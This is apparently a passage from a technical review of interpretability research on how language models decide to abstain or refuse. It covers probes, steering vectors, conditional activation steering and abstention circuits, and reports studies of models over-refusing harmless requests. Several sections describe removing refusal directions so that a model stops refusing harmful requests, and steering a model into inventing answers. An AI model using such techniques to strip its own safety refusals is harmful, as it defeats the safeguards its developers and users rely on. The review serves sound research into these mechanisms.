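| Natural Questions | RepLiQA | 88.4 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| SQuAD | MuSiQue | 53.8 | 48.6 | 77.0 |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD | 44.3 | 51.0 | 82.5 |
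| MuSiQue | RepLiQA | 50.2 | 65.0 | 90.8 |

The poor results in the fourth column come mostly from the threshold. With its original threshold, the SQuAD direction flagged 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions but left only 16.4% of the answerable ones unflagged. A threshold suited to MuSiQue changed these figures to 76.7% and 77.2%. The direction still separated the two groups, but the scores of both had shifted relative to the original threshold.

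Resetting the threshold requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and Lavi and colleagues used 800. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask has no such examples, so the results with the original threshold are the more realistic guide. With that threshold, the direction was significantly more accurate than the probe in 7 of the 12 transfers for each model. With new thresholds, it outperformed the probe in 11 of 12 for Llama and 10 of 12 for Gemma, but the researchers didn't reset the probe's threshold in the same way. The probe also follows an earlier design that uses the last layer, so some of its weakness on unfamiliar datasets may come from the choice of layer rather than from probing itself.

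The directions also transferred, less reliably, to questions without a passage. With new thresholds, they scored between 71.3 and 78.7 on SelfAware, which includes matters of opinion and questions without a scientific consensus. They scored only 59.1 to 61.9 on CREPE, where the questions contain false premises, so a direction that detects missing information in a passage apparently detects false premises poorly.

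Some of the measured errors came from flaws in the datasets. Lavi and colleagues read 100 misclassified questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions and found that 26 had the wrong label. They attributed 53 to the direction itself, and most of the rest to unclear questions or passages.

### Does adding it change behaviour?

Lavi and colleagues also tested their directions by steering. When they added the directions on every question at their highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting the directions at the same strength brought these rates down to 19.4% and 2.0%. So the directions that separate answerable from unanswerable questions can also control how often the models abstain.

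The steering test isn't fully independent of how the researchers chose the directions. They picked each one because adding it made "unanswerable" more likely, and they ran the test on validation examples too. This could inflate the effect, but it seems unlikely to explain a change this large.

A large enough push in any direction might disturb a model so much that it stops answering. To check for this, Itai and colleagues compared their abstention directions with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors caused no clear, systematic change in abstention, which suggests that the specific direction matters, although this control used only one run.

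To choose a steering strength, Itai and colleagues tried multiples from 2 to 32 of each unit vector in Qwen3-4B. They focused on 16 because it changed abstention the most while leaving most responses coherent. At 32, more than 10% of responses in some settings broke down, for example into repeated words. Steering in the early layers often had the same effect. The right strength depends on the model. The raw difference vectors in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were only about a tenth as long as those in Qwen3-4B, so the researchers used much smaller multiples there.

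Individual responses show what the intervention does. Asked when a made-up baseball team called the Eco Tough-Guys last had a no-hitter, Qwen3-4B correctly replied that it wasn't a recognised team. After the researchers subtracted the missing-knowledge direction, the model gave the date as June 15th, 2023. Its written reasoning changed too, and now placed the team in a real-sounding league. (The direction for one ground also affected some of the others.)

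They also measured how well the two groups' activations separate at each layer, using the Fisher discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between the group means with the variance within each group. A higher ratio means less overlap. For harmful requests it peaked at 2.65 in layer 21, and for missing knowledge at 1.15 in layer 23, roughly where steering worked best. For ambiguous questions the ratio did not rise notably in the middle layers, yet adding the ambiguity direction still made the model abstain more. A direction can evidently influence behaviour even where the two groups overlap heavily.

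These results come from two small models and English questions only. Itai and colleagues judged whether each response abstained but didn't systematically check whether the remaining answers were still correct or fluent, so a steered model could score well on abstention while giving worse answers to the questions it does answer.

### Using one direction to detect and another to refuse

Adding a single vector to every prompt makes a model refuse too often, so Lee and colleagues use two vectors in a method called conditional activation steering (CAST). A condition vector, *c*, detects the subject of the prompt, and a behaviour vector, *v*, induces refusal. Because neither vector has to both detect the subject and change behaviour, developers can build each from data suited to its purpose.

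To make the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 ordinary instructions and followed each with 100 typical openings for a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or for a helpful answer ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 pairs. They averaged the activations over the opening words only, since the instruction is the same on both sides of each pair. For a condition vector, where the prompts themselves differ, they averaged over all the tokens in each prompt.

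While the model runs, CAST changes an activation *h* to

*h′* = *h* + *f* · *α* · *v*,

where *α* sets the strength of the push and *f* is 1 if *h* meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. To decide this, the method projects *h* onto *c* and computes the cosine similarity between *h* and the projection. This works out as |*h·c*| / (|*h*||*c*|), a number between 0 and 1. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a tanh function, which limits large values.)

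With *c* = (1, 0), *v* = (0, 1), *α* = 2 and a threshold of 0.4, a prompt at (3, 4) scores 3/5 = 0.6, so the method adds *αv* = (0, 2) and moves it to (3, 6). A prompt at (1, 4) scores about 0.24, so the method leaves it unchanged. The score is an absolute value, so a prompt at (−3, 4) also scores 0.6 and the method adds (0, 2) to it.

Either a high or a low score can indicate the target subject, so Lee and colleagues search over layers, thresholds and both comparisons ("above" and "below"), then keep the combination that best separates the training prompts. In one of their examples, the model refuses a prompt as harmful when the similarity at layer 7 falls below 0.048. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which tested CAST with its official code, searched only the first 15 layers, or the first half of shallower models. Those layers are earlier than the ones where the abstention directions worked best, perhaps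 because a prompt's subject is easier to recognise than whether the model should answer it.

The same implementation checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. It applies the refusal vector throughout the response if the prompt meets the condition. Otherwise, nothing the model writes later can trigger the vector.

Developers can combine conditions with "or", so that a model refuses prompts about either hate speech or adult content. They can also reverse a condition to restrict a model to one subject. For example, flipping the comparison for a vector for legal questions gives the rule "if the prompt is not about legal advice, refuse." This doesn't change the model's weights, but the operator has to run the extra code whenever the model is in use.

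Like any other direction, the condition vector can capture differences other than the intended one. For the harmful condition, Lee and colleagues paired 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with randomly chosen Alpaca instructions, so the two sets differed in much more than harm. When *AlphaSteer* (2025) applied the procedure to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the maths problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold.

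## Why do models answer questions that they internally mark as unanswerable?

A probe can often detect an unanswerable question from the activations of a model that goes on to answer it. An informal experiment from an online forum tested Llama 3.1 8B on SelfAware, a dataset of 3,369 questions, about 1,030 of which have no knowable answer. A logistic probe on the last token of the question, at layer 15 of 32, separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind). The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

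The model also abstained on 641 of 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), slightly more often than on the unanswerable ones. Some of these refusals may be right, since a question can have an answer that a small model never learned. Others may be labelling errors, because a small language model judged which responses were abstentions, and its agreement with a human on 15 samples is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. The two kinds of question also came from different sources, so the probe could have relied partly on differences in style.

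Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, reported a similar gap in medical triage, where the model must notice when a patient's message describes a hazard. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 cases, including 144 hazards. A probe at layer 23 reached an AUROC of 0.982, meaning it scored a random hazard above a random harmless case 98.2% of the time. The model's written replies flagged only 45% of the hazards.

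Basu and colleagues call this a 53-point gap, but they are subtracting the model's detection rate from the probe's AUROC, which measures ranking. Their keyword program also failed to count replies such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider" as detections, and a better version raised the model's measured detection rate to 73%. The test data also made the probe's task easier. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only which collection a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83. There is probably still a gap, but it is much smaller than 53 points.

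### Does the model use what the probe reads?

One explanation is that the probe classifies these questions as unanswerable but the model does not. The model's activations for a question about transport in 2050 have to represent the year. A probe can learn that questions about 2050 are usually unanswerable, even if nothing in the model represents them as unanswerable. The label would then come from the probe's training data, and the model would have no signal to act on.

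The Llama experiment gives this reading some support. Among unanswerable questions, the ones the model answered scored slightly further towards the unanswerable end of a difference-in-means direction, on average, than the ones it declined. If the model used the signal to decide whether to answer, the declined questions should have scored further towards that end.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) measures how much a probe adds by comparing it with classifiers that see only the question. On 784 factual questions, a probe of Qwen3-1.7B predicted whether the answer would be correct only 2.4 percentage points better than the best of four such classifiers. Its advantage was 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the advantage in predicting correctness was 24.9 points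 for Llama 3.2 3B but 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. The idea that probes mostly detect features of the question therefore fits some models and signals much better than others.

Basu and colleagues tested this more directly by steering Qwen. They took the difference between its mean activations on hazards it had caught and on hazards it had missed, then added that difference to its activations. At the highest strength, steering corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and turned 4 of 65 correct detections into misses. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five misses and caused five, while a random direction corrected seven and caused seven.

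They also set 20 hazard-related features from a sparse autoencoder to the levels typical of correct detections, but this changed no outcomes. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The autoencoder may also have been poor, since they trained it on only 62,662 activations and it used about 1,455 features per token, which is a lot for a sparse autoencoder.

Even a direction that clearly affects behaviour may control less than its name suggests. Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B's activations towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. At the highest strength, every response opened with a typical refusal phrase, such as "As of", but only 30% were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations, worked about as well. The direction apparently controlled the opening words but not the rest of the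 response.

### Declining as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million features, and mapped which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt. They then tested these maps by changing features in the original model.

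When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no record of him. Features that are active in any conversation with the assistant helped switch on a group of "can't answer" features, which drove this response. Declining therefore seems to be the default, which Anthropic called counter-intuitive in its own summary. For the same question about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model said "Basketball".

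The interventions mostly supported this account. Turning on the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Turning them down for Jordan sometimes made it output words such as "Underspecified". These results build on *Do I Know This Entity?*, which found that name-recognition directions could make a model decline to answer or invent facts.

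Hallucinations can happen when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous deep-learning paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

This explains only part of the gap. In the Karpathy example, recognising the name weakens the "can't answer" features, so a probe that relied on them might miss the problem too. Nor does the explanation cover a question about transport in 2050, which contains no name to recognise. The evidence is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the Jordan question, and many interventions had to be very strong to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues say their maps gave satisfying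 insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Does every model decline by default?

Claude didn't show this default when Lindsey and colleagues used it as a plain text-completion model. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". They attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which trains the model not to guess when it acts as an assistant. If so, models with different training could have different defaults.

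Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B has the opposite default and answers unless something triggers a refusal. The model refused 147 questions, all about matters after its training cutoff, but none of the 156 questions it got wrong about earlier matters. A sparse autoencoder contained a feature that was active in every refusal and tied to the opening words "As of", but no comparable feature for wrong answers. The missing feature is weak evidence, though, because the autoencoder came from the base model and captured only about half of the variance in the activations.

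On questions about events after the training cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of those it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B refused 37%. Kazei suspects that post-training explains the difference. Llama 3's post-training included refusals for questions the model had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe nothing similar. But the model families also differ in other ways, so a proper test would vary the post-training recipe within one family.

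Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of the network that make the choice. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a response begins, a model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Some tokens tend to open an abstention, and the researchers treated all the others as opening an answer. They defined the commit-abstain margin for a question *x* as

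Δ(*x*) = highest answering logit − highest abstaining logit.

The margin is the score of the best answering token minus the score of the best abstaining token. If those scores are 14 and 12, the margin is +2, which predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full response in 97.6% of cases. On average, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more.

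Each layer of the network contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes the activation at each token. The model adds their outputs together, so if its final rescaling step is held fixed, the margin is also a sum:

Δ(*x*) = κ(*x*) + Σ *vₖ*(*x*).

Here *vₖ* is the contribution of component *k*, and κ covers the remaining terms. Suppose κ is 1, the early components contribute +7 and the late ones −5. The margin is then +3, so the model answers even though the late components shift it towards abstention.

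Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each component's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1 to find which components mattered most. They trained these multipliers to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then continued training with added pressure towards 1 or towards 0. They classed components that stayed on despite pressure towards 0 as commitment-promoting, and those that stayed off despite pressure towards 1 as abstention-promoting. In the median model, only 5.2% of components met either test.

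The commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier. Even when a model correctly abstained, the running total generally favoured answering for the first 80% of the layers, then dropped sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that abstention is a late correction, often too weak to reverse the earlier build-up towards answering.

Their own interventions complicate this explanation. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Before the intervention, the models wrongly declined and wrongly answered at about the same rate. Removing the commitment-promoting components mostly turned abstentions into answers, although their name suggests the opposite effect. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components carry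 much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. That may be right, but then "commitment-promoting" doesn't describe them very well.

"Default" can also refer to either a model's early tendency or its final response. Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude because it refuses readily, while Nguyen and colleagues found the same early tendency to answer in that model as in the other nine. Both can be true, since a model can favour answering in its early layers and still decline in the end. Post-training may affect how often the late correction overrides the early tendency without changing the order in which the two signals appear.

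### When a reasoning model keeps going

In a reasoning model, the internal signal that a question is unanswerable has more time to develop. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested five open reasoning models on maths problems with flaws such as missing information. The prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only 16.9% of the unanswerable problems in one test set, SUM. It made up answers to 27.8%, but most of its failures were on the other 55.3%, where it reached the 10,000-token limit without finishing.

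The researchers interrupted the unfinished responses whenever the model wrote "wait", and asked for a final answer. In more than half of these cases, the model could correctly answer "I don't know" at one of the interruptions. When asked, the models had also expressed less confidence in abstaining on problems they later failed.

To detect unanswerable problems automatically, the researchers trained a probe on activations from the models' reasoning about 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probe scores every token, and a monitor averages the scores so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and mostly passed 80% by the end. At each natural break in the reasoning, such as the word "wait", the monitor checks whether the estimated probability that the problem is unanswerable exceeds a threshold (0.6 for SUM, 0.5 for an easier test set). If it does, the system inserts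 an instruction not to assume missing facts and to say "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on them, and encourages the model to finish early.

These are some of the results on SUM, before and after adding the monitor and instruction:

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Correct on answerable problems | Tokens per unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% | 5,088 → 2,419 |
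| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% | 4,878 → 2,247 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% | 3,713 → 2,311 |

Abstention improves a lot with a small loss of accuracy, and the models waste fewer tokens. But much of the improvement in abstention still comes from prompting. Without the inserted instruction, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only 26.1% of the unanswerable problems.

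The probe helps choose when to insert the instruction. When the system instead waited for the model to give "I don't know" as an interim answer, abstention reached 53.1% and accuracy on answerable problems fell to 58.1%. Inserting the instruction at a fixed point in every response would be a useful further test of how much the timing matters.

### Putting a gate on the answer

If the signal predicts which questions are unanswerable, developers can connect it to an external gate without knowing why the model fails to act on it. Basu and colleagues suggest a version of this for triage, in which a probe flags likely errors for a person to review. The deflationary reading matters less here, because a gate only requires that the activations predict well.

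Nguyen and colleagues built a policy of this kind from the commit-abstain circuit. As the model reads the question, the policy records the contributions *vₖ* of 16 to 64 components and summary figures such as their mean and the total for each of the two types. A small neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the question is answerable. The policy abstains if this probability is below a threshold chosen on separate validation questions.

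Averaged over ten models and three datasets, the policy's decisions were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. An identical network given randomly chosen components from outside the circuit got about 69%, so the gain depended on which components were used. A plain logistic regression on the circuit's components achieved most of the gain.

Most of that gain came from declining fewer answerable questions:

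| Decision made by | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the model's margin | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Trained policy | 12.7% | about 24.5% |

(The last figure follows from the average accuracy if half the questions were unanswerable, which fits the other numbers.)

In deployment, a gate that only blocks answers could achieve the improvement in the second column but not the one in the first, because it can't recover answerable questions that the model declines. To recover those questions, the system would also have to make the model answer, perhaps by asking again with a different prompt.

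Running the policy adds very little computation, because the model has to process the question anyway and the extra network has at most about 17,000 weights. If the policy abstains before the first token, it also saves the computation needed to write an answer. It takes more effort to collect labelled questions, find the circuit in each new model, and get access to activations.

Wrong refusals are another drawback, and their number depends on what users ask. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable. At the error rates in the table, the policy would decline about 38 of them, along with about 121 answerable questions. A developer could lower the threshold so that the policy declines fewer questions, but the model would then answer more of the unanswerable ones.

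The policy's advantage over the sign of the margin averaged 12.2 points on the datasets used in training, but only 6.9 points on two others. On SelfAware, one of those two, the policy's accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B was 76.4%, compared with 65.5% for the sign of the margin. The probe in the forum experiment, which was trained on SelfAware itself, scored 97.4%. The methods and measures differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the probe's near-perfect score probably depends largely on features specific to SelfAware.

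A gate usually replaces the answer with a fixed message, which is a poor response when the user has only left out a detail, such as their dog's weight. Training could instead teach the model to use the signal and ask for the missing detail. Basu and colleagues propose fine-tuning guided by probe directions as one way to do this, but they tested only interventions on a running model.

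## Do different reasons for declining share one direction?

If a model produces "I don't know" and "I won't help with that" through the same direction, training it to admit ignorance might also make it refuse harmless requests. It might also withhold facts it knows after being trained to refuse dangerous requests. A developer trying to reduce needless "I don't know" responses could weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests without noticing.

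To test this, researchers have measured the angle between the directions for different reasons to decline, and have changed the activations along one direction to see whether other kinds of declining change too. They usually measure the angle with cosine similarity, the dot product of the two directions after each is scaled to length 1. It is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

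### Steering along one direction affects other grounds

Itai and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with each of their three directions (ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm) and tested it on all three kinds of question, using matched pairs of prompts throughout. Steering with the missing-knowledge or harm direction also changed how often the model abstained for the other two reasons. Subtracting the ambiguity direction, however, made the model abstain less on questions about invented things but barely affected its refusals of harmful requests.

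In one example, the model was asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall her. After the harm direction was subtracted, it answered that she was played by Emily Lacey, an actress it had made up. The harm direction had been computed entirely from harmful and harmless instructions, with no examples of missing knowledge.

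*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven directions, one for each category of prompt, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and an older Qwen 7B model. The categories include hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks the model can't perform, and questions that treat the model as a person. Each direction is the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts from its category and 32 benign prompts.

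Joad and colleagues steered the models with each direction on the same 200 prompts, 100 that the models should decline and 100 that they should answer. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered models declined exactly half of each group. After strong steering, Gemma declined 92–100% of the prompts it should decline and 93–100% of those it should answer, depending on the direction. The researchers conclude that the directions all act as one control knob, which makes the model decline more prompts of both kinds.

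When a model declines nearly everything, we can't learn much about how the directions differ, although the two rates reportedly also rose together at weaker strengths. One exception was steering Qwen with the direction for incomplete questions, which left the rates at 50% and 47%, almost where they started.

The wording of the responses varied more than the rates. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgements.

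### Removing a direction is more selective

Joad and colleagues also removed each direction by subtracting the component along it, (*r̂·x*)*r̂*, from every activation *x*. They tested this on a mixed pool of prompts that the models had correctly declined and counted how many the models now answered. The last column shows the effect of a single direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories.

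| Model | Answered after removing one category's direction | Answered after removing the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–14% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14–39% | 70% |
| Qwen-7B | 1–74% | 87% |

Almost any of these directions can make a model decline, but removing just one usually leaves most of the declining intact. The mixed direction presumably captures more of what the categories have in common.

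In a 2026 workshop paper, *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan found a clearer separation between safety refusals and abstention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing the safety direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%. The model abstained on 82% of questions it couldn't answer before the removal and 88% after, a change small enough to be chance.

The opposite test was less informative, because removing the missing-knowledge direction had only a weak effect. A linear probe on the same activations still classified held-out questions perfectly. This is another case where a property is easy to detect in the activations but hard to control by changing one direction.

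Aaliyan's result and the Susie Trenton example don't rule each other out, because the interventions, models and prompts differed. Removing a direction sets the activation's component along it to zero. Subtracting a fixed amount, as Itai and colleagues did, can push that component well below zero, to values it rarely takes otherwise.

### Why the cosine similarities disagree

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest comparison of missing knowledge and harm. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts, with the same topic and format within each set. One set might ask for the phone numbers of a character in a novel (missing knowledge) and a named neighbour (harm), with the Library of Congress and the building's management office as their respective answerable counterparts. They used these counterparts to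 compute a difference-in-means direction for each reason for declining, then compared the two directions.

Their cosine similarities are far higher than Aaliyan's:

| Study | Model | Directions compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Knowledge and harm | 0.79 |
| Son and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Knowledge and harm | 0.71 |
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Eleven categories | Typically 0.4–0.6 |
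| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Knowledge and harm | 0.19 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Ambiguity and knowledge | 0.16 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Ambiguity and harm | 0.09 |
| Aaliyan | Gemma-2-9B | Knowledge and harm | 0.12 |
| Aaliyan | Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge and harm | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |

Gemma-2-9B scores 0.71 in one study and 0.12 in another, so the choice of model can't explain the gap. The choice of layer explains some of it, since Son and colleagues report the layer where the two directions are most similar. But Aaliyan's highest figure for Llama at any layer is only 0.18, so most of the difference probably comes from the prompts.

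The matched sets may make the directions look more similar than they are. In the phone-number example, both edits replace a person with an institution, so both directions could partly encode that difference. The instructions for writing the answerable prompts recommended public institutions for both kinds of prompt. The knowledge prompts also come from sensitive topics such as surveillance and malware, and a model might decline to give a fictional character's phone number on privacy grounds.

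Son and colleagues checked whether the shared templates explained their result, and found that the answerable prompts had more similar activations than the declined ones. This doesn't rule out similar edits as the explanation. A second set of 125 matched examples, derived from an existing safety test, gave 0.76 in Qwen3.5-9B, so the result at least doesn't depend on one set of prompts.

They also report that each direction has a component of 0.92–0.95 along the line midway between the two. This component always equals √((1 + *c*)/2), where *c* is the cosine similarity between the directions, so it adds no evidence beyond the cosine similarity itself. It would be 0.71 even if the directions were perpendicular.

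Ten of the eleven directions in Joad and colleagues' study use the same pool of benign prompts, and subtracting the same mean from different groups makes the resulting directions more alike. Suppose two unrelated groups have means (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the benign prompts have a mean of (0, 0, 1). The directions are then (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.5. The study's similarities of 0.4–0.6 are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism for declining.

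A cosine similarity of 0.09 is unlikely to be chance, since random directions in Qwen3-4B usually have similarities within about 0.02 of zero. But two unrelated contrasts could easily overlap more than random vectors do, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. A better baseline would be the similarity between an abstention direction and directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a question is about sport.

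### Even one ground can involve several directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied only the refusal of harmful requests and still found more than one direction. They used gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to search for vectors that made a model refuse harmless instructions when added and stopped it refusing harmful ones when removed.

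They then searched for whole regions of such vectors. Each region is a cone, made of all the combinations

λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ,

where the vectors *bᵢ* are perpendicular, no λᵢ is negative and at least one is positive. They found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, though the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew.

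Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions can affect each other. Removing one weakened the other in later layers, because those layers combine information from both. They therefore searched for directions that didn't interact in this way and found several. Such a search could turn up vectors that work as interventions but play little part in the model's normal behaviour. They tested one of the directions and found that text added to a prompt could suppress it, so at least that direction responds to ordinary input.

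Mistaken refusals of harmless requests seem more varied than correct refusals. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmless tasks involving sensitive text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. They count such a task as harmless whatever the text says, which some developers would dispute. At layer 17, the mean direction for these mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. The mistaken-refusal direction also varied with the task, whereas a single direction captured about 80% of the variation among the harmful-request directions for different tasks.

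Removing the general harm direction did more damage to correct refusals than to mistaken ones. A method that steered separately for each task was more selective:

| Intervention | Mistaken refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the general direction | 55% → 25% | 65% → 20% |
| Steer separately for each task | 55% → 0% | 65% → 30% |

The second method is selective only by comparison with the first, since it still lost more than half of the correct refusals. The main data set is also small, with 48 mistaken refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, so it provides limited evidence about tasks in general. However, an extended set of twelve tasks showed the same pattern.

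### How a shared part and separate parts fit together

These results make sense if each direction combines a shared component, which affects whether the model declines, with one that represents the reason. For example, an activation could consist of three numbers representing, in order, the overall tendency to decline, missing knowledge and harm. The model could decline whenever the first number is above 1.5, and the larger of the other two could determine the wording.

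Let the knowledge direction be *k* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the harm direction be *h* = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.36. The table shows the first number after each intervention on three questions:

| Intervention | Ordinary question (0.5, 0, 0) | Unknown fact (3, 2, 0) | Harmful request (3, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50: answer | 3.00: decline | 3.00: decline |
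| Add 2*k* | 1.70: decline | 4.20: decline | 4.20: decline |
| Add 2*h* | 1.70: decline | 4.20: decline | 4.20: decline |
| Remove *k* | 0.32: answer | 0.96: answer | 1.92: decline |
| Remove *h* | 0.32: answer | 1.92: decline | 0.96: answer |
| Remove the average of *k* and *h* | 0.24: answer | 0.71: answer | 0.71: answer |

Adding either direction makes the model decline the ordinary question. With *k*, the activation becomes (1.7, 1.6, 0) and the response is "I don't know." With *h*, it becomes (1.7, 0, 1.6) and the response is "I can't help with that." But removing *k* affects only the response to the unknown fact, and removing *h* affects only the response to the harmful request. Removing the average direction stops both kinds of declining because it contains more of the common component. Joad and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

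Cosine similarity alone can't predict these effects, because they also depend on how later layers use the activation. If a later layer computes a score for declining, *w·x*, from the activation *x*, then adding a direction *r* scaled by *α* changes the score by *α*(*w·r*). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but if *w* is (1, 1), adding either one raises the score by the same amount. The low similarities in Qwen3-4B are therefore compatible with the cross-ground effects that Itai and colleagues observed.

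Son and colleagues similarly propose that the model first commits to declining and then specifies why. They converted their directions in the final layer into scores for possible output words. The part the directions shared gave high scores to words such as "sorry" and low scores to "sure" and "certainly". The difference between the knowledge and harm directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy".

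The evidence for the order is weaker. Son and colleagues took the part of the final layer's knowledge direction that isn't shared with harm, and measured how far each kind of prompt shifted the activations along it. The two kinds separated only in the last layers, where their shifts had opposite signs. The opposite signs in the final layer follow automatically from how they defined the shared part, so only the lack of an earlier separation is informative. They found a similar late separation when they used other layers as the reference, which strengthens the evidence. But these measurements show only when the activations differ along chosen directions, and a model could represent the reason for declining earlier in some other form.

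Their probe trained to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, while their knowledge probe classified only 58–63% of the harm prompts correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers suggest that the harm direction contains more of the common component. A poorly placed threshold could also explain some of the difference, as it did when Lavi and colleagues moved directions between datasets. The knowledge probe may also have learned to recognise invented names, which wouldn't help it identify harmful requests.

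### Does training one kind of declining change another?

Steering shows that different reasons for declining can interact. But fine-tuning can change many directions at once, so developers have to measure its side effects separately. After training a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, they should check how often it refuses harmless requests, especially ones that resemble harmful requests. After safety training, they should check how often it abstains on factual questions it used to answer correctly.

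Son and colleagues made both measurements while selecting models for their main analysis. They trained one copy of each model to decline questions outside its knowledge, and another to refuse unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones that look suspicious. They measured refusals of harmless requests on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and abstention on factual questions on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

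| Model | Harmless requests refused, before → after knowledge training | Trivia questions declined, before → after safety training | Trivia questions answered correctly, before → after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.4% → 59.6% | 17.2% → 32.3% | 63.1% → 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% → 54.8% | 24.5% → 40.0% | 45.3% → 39.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.8% → 68.6% | 12.2% → 41.9% | 68.2% → 45.5% |

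Safety training made all three models decline more trivia questions. Llama's share of wrong answers fell by less than one percentage point, so on balance nearly all the extra abstentions replaced correct answers. Knowledge training more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless requests and raised Qwen's substantially, but reduced Gemma's.

A change in one overall tendency to decline can't explain these results, so training must have affected declining differently depending on the reason. Safety training reduced refusals of harmless requests in every model, as intended, but increased abstention on trivia. In Gemma, knowledge training also raised refusals on a set of harmful requests from 57% to 70%, while refusals of harmless ones fell.

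The order of training also mattered. Models that received knowledge training and then safety training refused 15–32% of the harmless requests, while models trained in the reverse order refused 66–84%. Anyone who adds knowledge training to a model that already has safety training should therefore repeat the safety tests, including those on harmless requests.

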